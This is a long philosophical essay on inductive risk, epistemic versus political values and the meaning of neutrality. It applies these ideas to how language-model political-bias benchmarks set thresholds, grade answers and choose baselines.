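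In principle, this may be the best defence of value-free advice, since it leaves the political decision to people with the authority to make it.

 

A statement can be hedged so heavily that it is certainly true but useless, such as "a higher minimum wage may or may not reduce employment". An adviser has to stop hedging somewhere, and hedging less makes the advice more informative but also more likely to mislead. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues against Betz that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects on ethical grounds that hedging can shift responsibility onto others when scientists ought to offer their own scientific judgement.

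Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown (2017) further argued, in their chapter *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*, that scientists can't defer all the relevant choices to policymakers, because scientists make too many of these choices along the way and later results depend on earlier ones. Presenting several scenarios with different value assumptions helps only in part. As Dressel points out, somebody still has to define the scenarios, and that decision carries inductive risk too.

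### Replies about who should weigh the costs

Isaac Levi allowed that scientists accept hypotheses but distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it, a distinction Audi later used to assess Rudner's argument. A scientist can accept that a vaccine is free from virus without deciding to inoculate anyone. Someone who only wants the truth still needs some caution, because believing more means making more mistakes. But the aims of inquiry can determine how cautious to be, and suspending judgement is always an option. Before physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012, they demanded a signal that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million trials. Their reasons had nothing to do with public health or social justice, and included the number of places they had looked for a signal and the research that a false discovery would misdirect.

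Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, go further, arguing that inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible. In their account, researchers use significance levels to decide whether their data contain a real signal, and they accept a theory only after several methods have eliminated the alternatives. If the evidence leaves a question open, social values can't settle it and would probably make agreement harder, because people have no shared way to resolve disputes about such values. Douglas (2017), in *Why inductive risk requires values in science*, holds that standards internal to science can show how strong the evidence is, but not whether it is strong enough.

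Levi's distinction is a good defence of a physicist's beliefs, and perhaps of the probability that a model assigns to a claim. It is less useful for defending a model's answers, because answering a user is an action. The user may vote or spend money based on the answer, and usually can't wait for researchers to reach a consensus. Benchmarks of political neutrality also score answers, so a value-free estimate inside the model wouldn't make the model's score value-free.

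Dressel tests the argument on an ideal Bayesian, an agent that updates its probabilities correctly and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. This agent knows all the available evidence and puts the advancement of science first. It gives scientific benefits a weight of T and all other benefits a weight of 1 − T, so value-free science means setting T to 1. The agent can do this, so Dressel concludes that the argument fails to show that scientists must use non-epistemic values.

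The argument better supports the claim that they sometimes should. When two options are equally good for science, the ideal agent could choose at random, but it would be wrong to pass up a social benefit it could secure without harming science. When one option is clearly better for science, the agent should choose it regardless of the social benefits. Dressel thinks ties are fairly common, because the evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.4. Language models probably face ties more often than scientists do. "Most studies find small effects" and "some studies find job losses" can both be accurate summaries of the same research, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which a model should put first.

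Dressel also warns that when the costs are very uneven, the evidence can stay in the calculation but make no practical difference. If C1 is 999 and C2 is 1, the threshold is 0.999, and in most policy research no claim will ever reach it. The costs can even reverse, as with a placebo that helps patients only because they hold a false belief about it. Someone who weighed such consequences would prefer the error to the truth. These cases count against letting a developer choose any costs it likes, even if every threshold implies some costs.

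*A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) accepts that science should serve society and argues that scientists should ignore social consequences for this very reason. It points out that if scientists and policymakers both allow for the same harm, the final decision may be skewed. Suppose the best estimate of a chemical's safe dose is 100 units. A cautious toxicologist reports 50, and a regulator who takes this for the best estimate halves it again to 25, a limit neither would have chosen with full information. The paper also argues that individual scientists are badly placed to frame social decisions and assess all their consequences.

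Under this objection, someone else sets the threshold. This makes sense when a federal agency uses a model to summarise research, since officials have the duty, and often the knowledge, to weigh the consequences of error. It is less convincing when a voter asks a chatbot about a ballot measure on the way to the polling station. The voter could weigh those consequences only if the answer showed how uncertain the evidence is.

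### Thresholds in a model's answers

A model's hedges show much of its threshold for asserting a claim. At a probability of 0.6, it could write that a higher minimum wage "will", "will probably" or "might" reduce employment. If it writes "will" for one party's claims and "might" for the other party's equally well-supported claims, it is biased, and a tester could detect the bias by comparing the two.

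A developer could prevent this by requiring the same threshold for every political claim. That would be an improvement, but the choice of threshold could still favour one side. A high threshold helps whoever benefits when a model reports no established effect. This is usually the manufacturer in a dispute about whether a chemical causes cancer, and supporters of the minimum wage in a dispute about whether it destroys jobs. Whether the advantages cancel out depends on which topics users ask about.

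Short answers make the problem harder, because hedges take up space. A two-sentence summary of a vaccine's effects must either mention or omit a serious side effect that occurs once in 100,000 doses. Mentioning it may frighten people away from a useful vaccine, and omitting it may deprive them of a fact they would have wanted. Betz's conditionals would help in a long report, but most of them would not fit in two sentences.

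Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the trade-off either, since refusing is also a decision. Suppose a user with an old criminal conviction asks whether they can vote, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If it answers yes and is wrong, the user may break the law. If it refuses, an eligible citizen may not vote. Under the formula, the model should answer unless an unlawful vote is more than nine times as bad as a lost one, and Americans disagree along party lines about how to compare the two. Referring the user to an election office makes refusing less harmful, but some users won't call.

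Training can set these thresholds without anyone writing them down. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and minus four points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p is above 0.8, the same threshold as with costs of 4 and 1. If a wrong answer also scores nothing, C1 is zero, and the model does best by always guessing.

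Rewards for political neutrality can also shift the threshold. Anthropic has used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some responses over others, to train Claude on a set of character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". If a well-supported finding is popular with only one party, stating it plainly could make a model easier to identify as conservative or liberal. Suppose the plain statement carries a penalty K whether or not the finding is true. The threshold then becomes (C1 + K)/(C1 + C2). With C1 and C2 both at 1, a penalty of 0.5 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 1, where no amount of evidence makes the plain statement worthwhile. Anthropic also lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, which favors the plain statement, but its post gives no weights for the two aims.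 Training a model on OpenAI's coverage axis would create a similar penalty whenever the grader thought a plain answer had left out a legitimate viewpoint.

### Whose values they are

If a language model has no values, perhaps its thresholds can't express value judgements. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) considers a similar puzzle about people who rely on tools they don't understand. Any belief involves four conditional values: how good it is to believe the claim if it is true, how bad it is to believe it if it is false, how bad it is not to believe it if it is true, and how good it is not to believe it if it is false. These values are sometimes clearly personal. Barry Marshall, who showed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, took ambiguous early evidence more seriously than his colleagues did, partly because his research funding was running out and he needed a breakthrough.

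But a hospital technician who follows a standard blood test may not know what error rates its designers accepted, and a user of proprietary software may have no way to find out. In such cases, Magnus argues, the trade-off still exists, but the values behind it may belong to an institution or to people who set up the practice long ago. This persistence of old trade-offs is called "value inertia". The trade-off may also reflect nobody's values, as when an engineer with a deadline ships whatever works.

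A language model's thresholds for asserting a claim probably have several sources. A company chooses some of the rewards used in training, the people who rate sample answers apply their own standards, and the writers of the training text had already decided how confidently to state things. Some thresholds may be accidents of training that nobody has noticed. An accidental threshold wouldn't breach the White House order's rule on intentionally encoded judgements, but it affects users in the same way as a deliberate one.

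A threshold that reflects nobody's values, such as one chosen at random, may be value-free in origin, but it still determines which of two possible errors users are more likely to suffer. People who want neutral models therefore have to say whether they mean models that nobody has slanted or models whose errors don't favour one side, and only the second can be tested from the answers alone.

### The benchmark's own cut-off

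Labeling an answer as biased or unbiased in a benchmark also means accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The benchmark can flag a balanced answer as biased or miss a slanted one. The same formula applies, with C1 as the harm from a false alarm and C2 as the harm from missed bias.

If the grader's probabilities are accurate, the cut-off of 0.5 in Anthropic's Paired Prompts treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad. A government agency might consider a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, and it would then fail any pair with more than a 0.2 probability of unequal treatment. A vendor that could lose a contract over a false alarm might prefer to fail only pairs above 0.8.

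Suppose a model produces 100 pairs, and the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability of 0.95 for 50 of them, 0.7 for 30 and 0.3 for 20. The model scores 80% with Anthropic's cut-off, 50% with the agency's and 100% with the vendor's. Its answers are the same in all three cases, and OMB's memorandum doesn't settle which score a buyer should use.

Adding criteria has a similar effect, since fewer pairs then pass. Anthropic's example is a rule that words like "although" must appear in the same position in both answers, say within the first ten words, which even balanced answers would rarely satisfy. Suppose a balanced pair has a 95% chance of passing each check, a slanted pair has a 70% chance, and the checks are independent. The table shows how often a test would make each kind of mistake if a pair had to pass every check.

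| Number of checks | Balanced pairs that fail | Slanted pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 3 | 14% | 34% |
| 10 | 40% | 3% |

No row is correct on statistical grounds alone. Anthropic's "happy medium" between comprehensiveness and achievability is a reasonable choice of this kind, but someone more worried about slanted models would choose a stricter test. OpenAI makes a comparable choice with a rubric so strict that its own reference answers don't score a perfect zero. Researchers who use quizzes also make such a choice when they decide how far from the centre a model must be to count as "left-leaning".

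Jeffrey's advice is easier to follow here than in a chatbot's answers. A developer could publish the grader's probability for every pair, and each agency could then apply a cut-off based on how serious it considered each kind of error. An agency would have the time and staff to do this, unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question. But the agency couldn't undo the choices that went into the probabilities, such as which topics to include and what the grader should count as equal treatment.

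## Separating epistemic values from political ones

A grader model that rewards good answers and penalises slanted ones has to distinguish an answer's quality from its political slant. In Anthropic's test, for instance, the better of two explanations is the more comprehensive, clear and accurate one. These criteria look like epistemic values, which the value-free ideal permits. But some philosophers argue that such values can favour one side of a political dispute, and a benchmark that rewards them might then reward that side's politics as if it were quality.

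### Kuhn's list and McMullin's defence

The best-known list of epistemic values comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. A good theory has five characteristics:

- Accuracy. Its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency. It contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related matters.
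- Scope. It explains much more than it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity. It brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness. It leads to new findings.

Kuhn thought scientists could share all five values and still reasonably disagree, because each value is imprecise and they often conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time needed a stationary earth to explain how stones fall. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in one sense, because he needed one circle per planet to explain their general behaviour and Ptolemy needed two, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system.

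In *Values in Science* (1983), the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished two judgements that scientists make about qualities such as simplicity and accuracy. They evaluate a theory when they judge how simple or accurate it is, and they value a quality when they decide how much it should count. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein did not dispute the predictive accuracy of quantum theory, but Einstein thought it lacked coherence, simplicity and consistency with the rest of physics, while Bohr gave its successful predictions more weight. Their disagreement was about values but was not political. Two graders can likewise disagree about the quality of an answer for reasons unrelated to politics.

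McMullin considered these values epistemic because scientists have reason to think that following them leads toward the truth. His evidence is that scientists developed these criteria over centuries of finding out which theories held up. He conceded that nobody can check the criteria by comparing a theory directly with the world. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects even to calling them values, because the word suggests that people may choose them freely. People can legitimately hold opposing values, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong.

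Even if every item on the list is a sign of truth, a single quality score has to combine them somehow. Suppose a grader gives one explanation of rent control 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for comprehensiveness, and gives another 7 and 9. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total, the first explanation scores higher, 7.8 to 7.6. If the two criteria count equally, the second scores higher, 8 to 7.

Using rankings instead of numerical scores does not help. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses Samir Okasha's argument, based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can turn separate rankings for accuracy, simplicity and scope into one overall ranking. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, ABC on accuracy, BCA on scope and CAB on simplicity. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two,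 so majority rule produces no overall winner. Weighted scores avoid this problem, but somebody has to choose the weights.

### Longino's rival list

In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, the philosopher Helen Longino drew on the work of feminist scientists and critics of science to compile a different list.

| Longino's list | What it favours | Kuhn's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical adequacy | Agreement with observations | Accuracy, which is the same value |
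| Novelty | Theories that depart from accepted ones or explain what those neglect | Consistency with accepted theories |
| Ontological heterogeneity | Treating different kinds of things as equally basic, and not as versions of one standard type | Simplicity |
| Mutuality of interaction | Explanations in which several factors influence one another | None discussed |
| Applicability to human needs | Research that could reduce hunger, illness or environmental damage | Fruitfulness |
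| Diffusion of power | Research that doesn't require costly equipment or rare expertise | Fruitfulness |

Longino argues that, in some settings, Kuhn's values are no less political than the alternatives, not that feminists should adopt this list. Standard economic models, for instance, treated the head of a household as its economic actor and assumed that a spouse, children or elderly parents had the same interests. Having only one kind of actor kept the theory simple, but it also hid conflicts within families and, according to Longino, helped justify welfare policies designed around a single decision-maker.

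A model that gives family members separate interests is more complicated than one that treats the family as a single unit. If both fit the data equally well, simplicity counts against the more complicated model only if simpler theories are more likely to be true. Longino argues that someone who favors the simpler model without grounds for believing this is using method "in the service of politics". A chatbot faces a similar choice when a user asks how a tax change would affect families. Reporting the effect on household income gives a clear answer but leaves out who in the household gets the money.

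The argument shows that a preference for simplicity can have political effects, but not that people hold it for political reasons or that it always helps the same side. Longino also kept Kuhn's first value, accuracy. She wrote that endorsing novelty does not justify departing from empirical adequacy, though she thought empirical adequacy was harder to apply than it looks. So even on her account, penalising a model for misreporting the unemployment rate does not require a feminist or an anti-feminist position.

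### Whether a value leads to truth

Other doubts concern how people apply and justify epistemic values. According to Elliott, Phyllis Rooney argued in 1992 that non-epistemic values often influence how people apply epistemic ones, and she later described a "borderlands" between the two. For example, a grader who values accuracy might demand a source for every claim about voter fraud but none for claims about voter suppression.

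According to Longino, Larry Laudan argued in 1984 that scientific values can't justify themselves, because theories, methods and aims all support one another and people can criticise any of them. He still seems to have thought this network didn't depend on social considerations. His argument therefore opens Kuhn's list to revision without making it political.

Some of Kuhn's values, such as broad scope, may not be signs of truth. A broader claim has more ways to be wrong. "Rent control reduces construction in every large city" can't be more probable than "rent control reduces construction in Berlin", because the first claim implies the second. Scope is still worth wanting because it makes a true theory more useful, but a grader who rewards broad answers isn't rewarding them for being more likely to be true.

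Daniel Steel's definition may be the best defence of the distinction. Steel counts a value as epistemic if it promotes the attainment of truth, and accepts that the same quality can do so in one context and not in another. Simplicity helps when data are noisy, since a complicated curve may fit the noise, but it can mislead when the subject is itself complicated. Under this definition, Longino's examples show that simplicity is sometimes not an epistemic value, but they don't show that epistemic values can't be separated from political ones.

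Elliott objects in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that scientists may not know which values are epistemic in a given case until they know which beliefs are true. This makes the definition a poor guide for working scientists, but benchmark designers can often use questions whose answers are known. They could check whether the answers that a grader calls "comprehensive" are also more often correct. If they are not, comprehensiveness is not serving as an epistemic value in that test. The designers would still have to assume that the result holds for questions without known answers.

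A socially motivated choice can also count as good for knowledge under Steel's definition. Alison Wylie and Lynn Hankinson Nelson give an example from archaeology in a chapter of *Value-Free Science?*. Researchers had assumed that women's activities left no evidence because they involved perishable things such as baskets. As more women became archaeologists, researchers paid closer attention to those activities and found that the assumption was wrong. The political origin of a question therefore doesn't show that the answer is biased.

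### The gap between data and conclusions

According to the gap argument, which builds on Longino's work, scientists always need background assumptions to get from data to a conclusion. For example, they need such assumptions to treat data showing that two things rise together as evidence that one causes the other. With different assumptions, the same data can support a different hypothesis.

Suppose a state raises its minimum wage and employment among its young workers falls by 1%. In the state next door, which kept its old minimum wage, employment among young workers rises by 1%. If the neighbour shows what would have happened without the increase, the increase reduced employment by about 2%. But a more distant state with similar industries also kept its old minimum wage, and employment there fell by 1%. Using that state as the comparison gives an estimated effect of zero. The employment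 figures alone don't show which comparison is right, and an economist who dislikes minimum wages may find the neighbour more convincing.

As Kristen Intemann pointed out, the argument shows that values can fill the gap but not that they should. The economist could instead check which of the two states had followed the same trend as the first one in earlier years. This evidence would narrow the gap, though the economist would also have to assume that the pattern would have continued. Where no such check settles the choice, Justin Biddle would let scientists rely on non-epistemic values instead of suspending judgement.

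A language model needs background assumptions to decide which studies are strong. If it treats only randomised trials as strong evidence, it will have plenty for many drugs and very little for gun laws, because researchers can't assign gun laws to states at random. A looser standard would admit studies that compare states before and after a law, along with their errors. Either standard can be defended on epistemic grounds. A model that accepts only randomised trials on gun laws but accepts before-and-after comparisons on tax cuts is much harder to defend, since trials are equally impractical for both. A benchmark could detect this inconsistency without its designers having to decide which standard is right.

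Longino's remedy is criticism from people with different points of view. She says a scientific community needs recognised places for criticism, shared standards, beliefs that change in response to criticism, and equality of intellectual authority, though people's authority can still depend on their training. Benchmark designers could apply this by asking economists who disagree about minimum wages to criticise the grading instructions before testing any model.

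### Words and measures that contain values

Sometimes the value judgement is in the claim itself. Anna Alexandrova calls claims about empirical relationships "mixed claims" when at least one variable incorporates a moral judgement. Claims about friendship and well-being are mixed, and so are claims about poverty or inequality. Suppose a country has only two households, whose incomes change as follows.

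| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer household | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Richer household | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| Ratio of incomes | 10 | 9.3 |
| Gap between incomes | $180,000 | $250,000 |

Inequality has fallen if it is measured by the ratio and risen if it is measured by the gap. A government would probably cite the ratio and its opponents the gap, and both figures would be correct.

The standard reply is that scientists can state the definition they use. For example, "The ratio of incomes fell from 10 to 9.3" is true whatever anyone thinks about fairness. Elliott answers that the choice of definition is still value-laden, like the choice between gross domestic product and the Human Development Index. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga defend a narrower ideal that excludes values only from scientific inference, so it may be compatible with value-laden concepts.

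A model can solve much of the problem by stating the definition it uses. It can give both the ratio and the gap in one sentence, and a grader can check both figures. But real inequality statistics also differ in whether they cover income or wealth, whether they count taxes and benefits, and whether they describe the whole population or only the richest 1%. A short answer has to leave out most of these alternatives, so the user will learn what the chosen figure means but may not learn that another would have given a different impression.

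Definitions are less useful when the dispute is about a word's connotations. A model that answers a question about abortion must choose between "fetus" and "unborn child". "Fetus" has a precise medical meaning, which is an epistemic reason to use it, but many opponents of abortion think it makes a child sound like a specimen. "Unborn child" implies an answer to the disputed moral question. A model could explain that it uses "unborn child" only to mean a fetus, but that wouldn't remove the implication.

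Accuracy rules out some terms. Six weeks into a pregnancy, the medical term is "embryo", so "fetus" would be a mistake whatever the user's politics. Where accuracy doesn't settle the choice, a model could copy the user's term, but opposing users would then get different vocabulary, and OpenAI's grader might treat the copying as amplifying the user's stance. The model could also use the medical term for everyone, which would be consistent, but some users would not see it as neutral.

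Elliott goes further and counts a concept as value-laden whenever its use has social consequences. That covers so many concepts, including "inflation" and "vaccine", that it can't be what people mean by political slant. A benchmark that penalised all of them would penalise almost every useful answer.

### Johnson's argument about algorithms

Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies Longino's argument to machine learning. Programs that learn from data face the same gap as scientists, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish motives could not build a value-free program.

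Johnson argues that an engineer who chooses a simple statistical model over a flexible one will eventually have to justify the choice by what the program is for, which depends on social and political facts. She also argues that seemingly neutral qualities, such as simplicity, take on the values of their surroundings. US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials hadn't accounted for average differences in metabolism. About twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should. In Johnson's view, a preference for simplicity had led researchers to treat male bodies as the standard.

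The Ambien case is a good argument against trusting simplicity, but a weaker one against separating epistemic values from political ones. The dose was wrong for women, and even a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to correct it. Steel could say that simplicity did not promote truth in that trial.

Johnson's discussion of COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, raises a harder problem. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Computer scientists then proved that such a program can't be equally well calibrated for two groups and also have equal rates of false positives and false negatives, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend equally often.

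The same conflict can arise when grading for political bias. Suppose a model gives slanted answers to conservative users more often than to liberal ones, and a grader checks 100 answers to each group.

| | Conservative users | Liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are slanted | 50 | 20 |
| Slanted answers the grader flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Fair answers the grader wrongly flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
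| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |

The grader catches the same share of slanted answers for both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct. But a fair answer to a conservative is four times as likely to be flagged as slanted. Equalising that rate would make one of the other two rates unequal. A designer instructed to be accurate would still have to choose which kind of equality to give up.

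In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Tom Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that non-epistemic judgements inevitably enter the design of learning programs, but denies that epistemic reasons therefore reduce to non-epistemic ones. His example is a 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits. Its designers used the same feature detectors across the whole image because a shape that matters in one place is likely to matter in another, which is an epistemic reason based on knowledge about images. They also needed a measure of error that the training method could handle, so that choice was partly a matter of convenience. Neither choice looks political, so showing that a choice is not purely epistemic doesn't show that it favours the left or the right.

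Handwritten digits are an easy case for Sterkenburg, because the correct label for a 7 doesn't depend on anyone's politics. A language model also learns from people or grader models that judge which of two answers is better. For a question about the boiling point of water, these judgements mostly track accuracy. For a question about abortion, "better" may mean clearer, kinder or closer to the rater's own view, and the training signal combines all three in one number. Johnson's argument is therefore stronger for this stage of training than for the digit reader, even if Sterkenburg is right about the logic.

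### Restricting a benchmark to clear cases

The boundary between epistemic and political values is blurred, but there are clear cases on either side. A wrong election date, an invented quotation and a miscalculated percentage are errors of accuracy. Telling an undecided voter who only asked for the polling hours to support one party is political. The choice between two inequality measures is harder to classify.

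A benchmark could cover only the clear cases. Its designers might ask people from opposing parties to sort possible faults into "factual error", "political favour" and "unclear", and keep only the faults that nearly all of them label a factual error or nearly all of them label political favour. The benchmark could also include consistency checks, such as whether a model requires the same kind of evidence for comparable claims from each side. Errors and favouritism should have separate scores, because combining them would mean deciding how much each one counts.

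The choice of cases could still slant the results. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner describe how companies can shape a field without biasing any individual researcher, by funding those whose methods tend to give favourable results. A benchmark with 80 questions about false beliefs common among Republicans and 20 about those common among Democrats could be correct on every item and still give most of its points for correcting Republicans. Designers can balance the numbers, but they would need a way to decide which false beliefs are similarly important.

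The restriction also leaves out much of what people complain about. A model could get every date right, never endorse a candidate, and still consistently choose statistics that favor one party. A perfect score would show that the model avoided plain errors and open partisanship on the questions tested, so "political neutrality" would be a misleading name for what the benchmark measures.

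## The case that neutrality is not one quantity

A more basic objection to the benchmarks is that "political neutrality" doesn't name a single quantity, so even a perfect test couldn't measure it. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the true value. If bathroom scales show 72 kilograms for someone who weighs 70, they have a bias of 2 kilograms, and nobody could calculate that without knowing the person's real weight. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. When researchers report a model's political bias, they usually mean its deviation from neutrality. But neutrality has no agreed definition, so neither does deviation from it. The paper instead measures ideology, which political scientists define by the pattern of positions someone expresses.

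Developers have to decide what should be neutral, as well as choose a neutral value to measure from. It could be the developers' intentions, the model's rules, its answers, or the influence of those answers on voters.

### Procedure, aim and effect

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality that people may want from a state:

- Neutrality of procedure. People can justify the rules for reaching a decision without relying on contested moral values.
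- Neutrality of aim. Whoever makes the decision does not intend to favour any side.
- Neutrality of effect. The decision does not help one side more than another.

Rawls thought his theory of justice achieved neutrality of aim but not of procedure or effect. He considered neutrality of effect impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably shape which views people come to hold (Dai and Xiao, 2025, *Embracing Contradiction*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though Wall argued in 2001 that they do so too quickly.

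An answer can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass that 60% of residents support, and many of them ask a chatbot how to vote. The developer doesn't care which side wins and has told the model to give the three best-supported arguments for each side in equal space. The answer is neutral in aim and probably in procedure. But the supporters have already spent heavily on leaflets, so residents know the arguments for the bypass and learn mainly the arguments against it, and support falls to 52%. The answer has helped the opponents, so it is not neutral in effect. To leave support unchanged, the model would have to give the supporters more space or leave out some of the opponents' arguments, which would break the developer's instruction.

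Even the direction of the effect depends on the comparison. Compared with no answer, the chatbot moved the vote 8 points against the bypass. But if residents who had heard equally from both campaigns would have split 50–50, support is still 2 points above that baseline, and the chatbot has corrected only part of the leaflets' influence.

Aldahoul and colleagues found the opposite case, in which models had political positions but no measurable effect. They randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a language model. Models told to argue for one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. The researchers detected no persuasive effect in ordinary conversations, and they could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Months of daily use might have a larger effect than one conversation. Still,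 a model could score as biased on a quiz even though an ordinary conversation with it has no detectable effect on a voter's opinions.

### Equal treatment

The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, argues that neither neutrality of aim nor neutrality of effect captures what people usually mean by a neutral state. Suppose legislators establish an official church because they expect it to make citizens more loyal, not because they think its teachings are true. They do not aim to promote a religion, yet most people would say that the state has taken sides. Neutrality of effect is too demanding, since almost no policy achieves it. Even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive.

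Patten's alternative is neutrality of treatment, which requires a state's policies to accommodate rival ways of life equally. If a council lets any group book a playing field, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if the town has too few cricketers for a match. Anthropic's Paired Prompts test is close to this idea because it compares what each side receives, not what happens afterwards. The statistical objection is weaker here because equal treatment has a natural zero, where the two answers do not differ.

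Testers still need a way to measure treatment that doesn't reduce to measuring its effects. In Patten's example, a philanthropist supporting two projects could give them equal sums or whatever sums would make them equally successful. Money is easy to count, but a chatbot's answer has no comparable unit, since two 500-word essays can differ greatly in quality. Anthropic's grading takes into account whether an argument is persuasive, and a persuasive argument is one that tends to change readers' minds, so this measure of treatment depends partly on expected effects. Checking only whether the model completed both requests would avoid this problem but miss much of what makes an essay good.

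States can also treat people equally in different ways. Patten describes three strategies: staying out of an activity, providing only services that nearly everyone needs, such as a fire brigade, and supporting each group's activities separately. A chatbot could likewise refuse all political requests, give out only polling hours and registration deadlines, or write speeches for every party. *What is Neutrality?* (2014) adds proportional and compensatory neutrality to the more familiar kind that keeps religious and cultural expression out of public life. If three parties have 60%, 30% and 10% of the vote, a proportional answer would presumably divide its space in those shares, while a compensatory one would give the smallest party extra space to make up for its lack of publicity. The answer could also give each party a third. A tester who counts paragraphs has to know which division the model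 was supposed to use.

### Raz's argument that neutrality is unattainable

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a state can't be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, explains and defends the argument. For Raz, being neutral between two parties means helping or hindering them equally. One of his examples is Uruguay, which had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something that was useful to both countries but that only one of them lacked. If it had started supplying that country during the war, most people would have said that it had broken its neutrality. But if withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay also broke its neutrality by staying out.

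Whether Uruguay was neutral therefore depends on whether the baseline is what it was already doing or what it could have done. In the general version of this argument in Raz's book, different baselines always lead to conflicting verdicts, and there are no rational grounds for preferring one. Refusing to act doesn't solve the problem. Raz borrowed an example from Alan Montefiore, in which a father knows that if he stays out of his two children's quarrel, the older one will win. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to discuss an election leaves voters with whatever the campaigns tell them, which helps the campaign with more money.

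Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. Narrow neutrality requires equal help only with things the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons. Comprehensive neutrality also covers things they would want anyway but that matter to the conflict, such as food. Raz thought only comprehensive neutrality was enough for a state, because people use almost everything a state provides in pursuing their idea of a good life. For a chatbot, narrow neutrality might cover campaign speeches and debate preparation. Comprehensive neutrality would also cover history lessons and summaries of wage statistics, since these can change how someone votes. It is hard to imagine how a developer could equalise their effects.

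Wojciech Sadurski replied that many conflicts are narrower than Raz allowed. People who disagree about banning obscene books can at least agree that the dispute is about that law, and the state can try to be neutral there without equalising everything else. His point seems to apply to benchmarks, because they cover a limited list of requests. A developer could claim neutrality on election questions without claiming it for history lessons.

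Iwasa answers that even narrow neutrality is almost impossible once a dispute has more than two sides. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6. The state can provide 1 unit, which is 5 away from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, providing 1 favours that citizen, and no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa notes that the state could come closer to neutrality by providing 1,000 units, which nobody wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are closer only in proportion, since the largest gap between them grows from 5 to 10. A model that gave everyone the same irrelevant reply would be neutral in much the same way. All this defines neutrality as equal distance. If it instead meant giving each citizen's wish equal weight in an average, 1 would be the neutral amount with or without the third citizen.

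Raz also wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use this remark in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* to defend approximations of neutrality.

### Different baselines give different zeros

Raz's point about baselines also applies when testers measure only a model's stated positions. Suppose a model says that the minimum wage should be $12 an hour. The table uses invented figures to show how the model's lean would depend on the baseline.

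| Baseline | Zero point | The model's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a quiz scale from $0 to $20 | $10 | $2 to the left |
| Midpoint between parties that propose $8 and $18 | $13 | $1 to the right |
| Median voter | $15 | $3 to the right |
| Median recommendation from a panel of economists | $11 | $1 to the left |

The centre of the quiz depends on where its author chose to end the scale. The midpoint between the parties depends on what they propose. If the first party raised its figure from $8 to $12, the midpoint would rise to $15 and the model's lean would triple, although its answer hadn't changed. The median voter is a more democratic baseline, but by that standard a model that repeated a popular prejudice would count as neutral. Economists are better judges of how a minimum wage affects employment than of what the wage should be, because any recommendation requires weighing lost jobs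 against higher pay.

These zero points also differ between countries and change over time. A model that defends tax-funded healthcare for everyone is left of centre in the United States, but in Britain both Labour and the Conservatives officially support such a system. Most Republicans in Congress voted for free-trade agreements in the 2000s, but a Republican president has since made tariffs central to his economic policy. An answer that criticises tariffs is now much further from the party's position than it was then.

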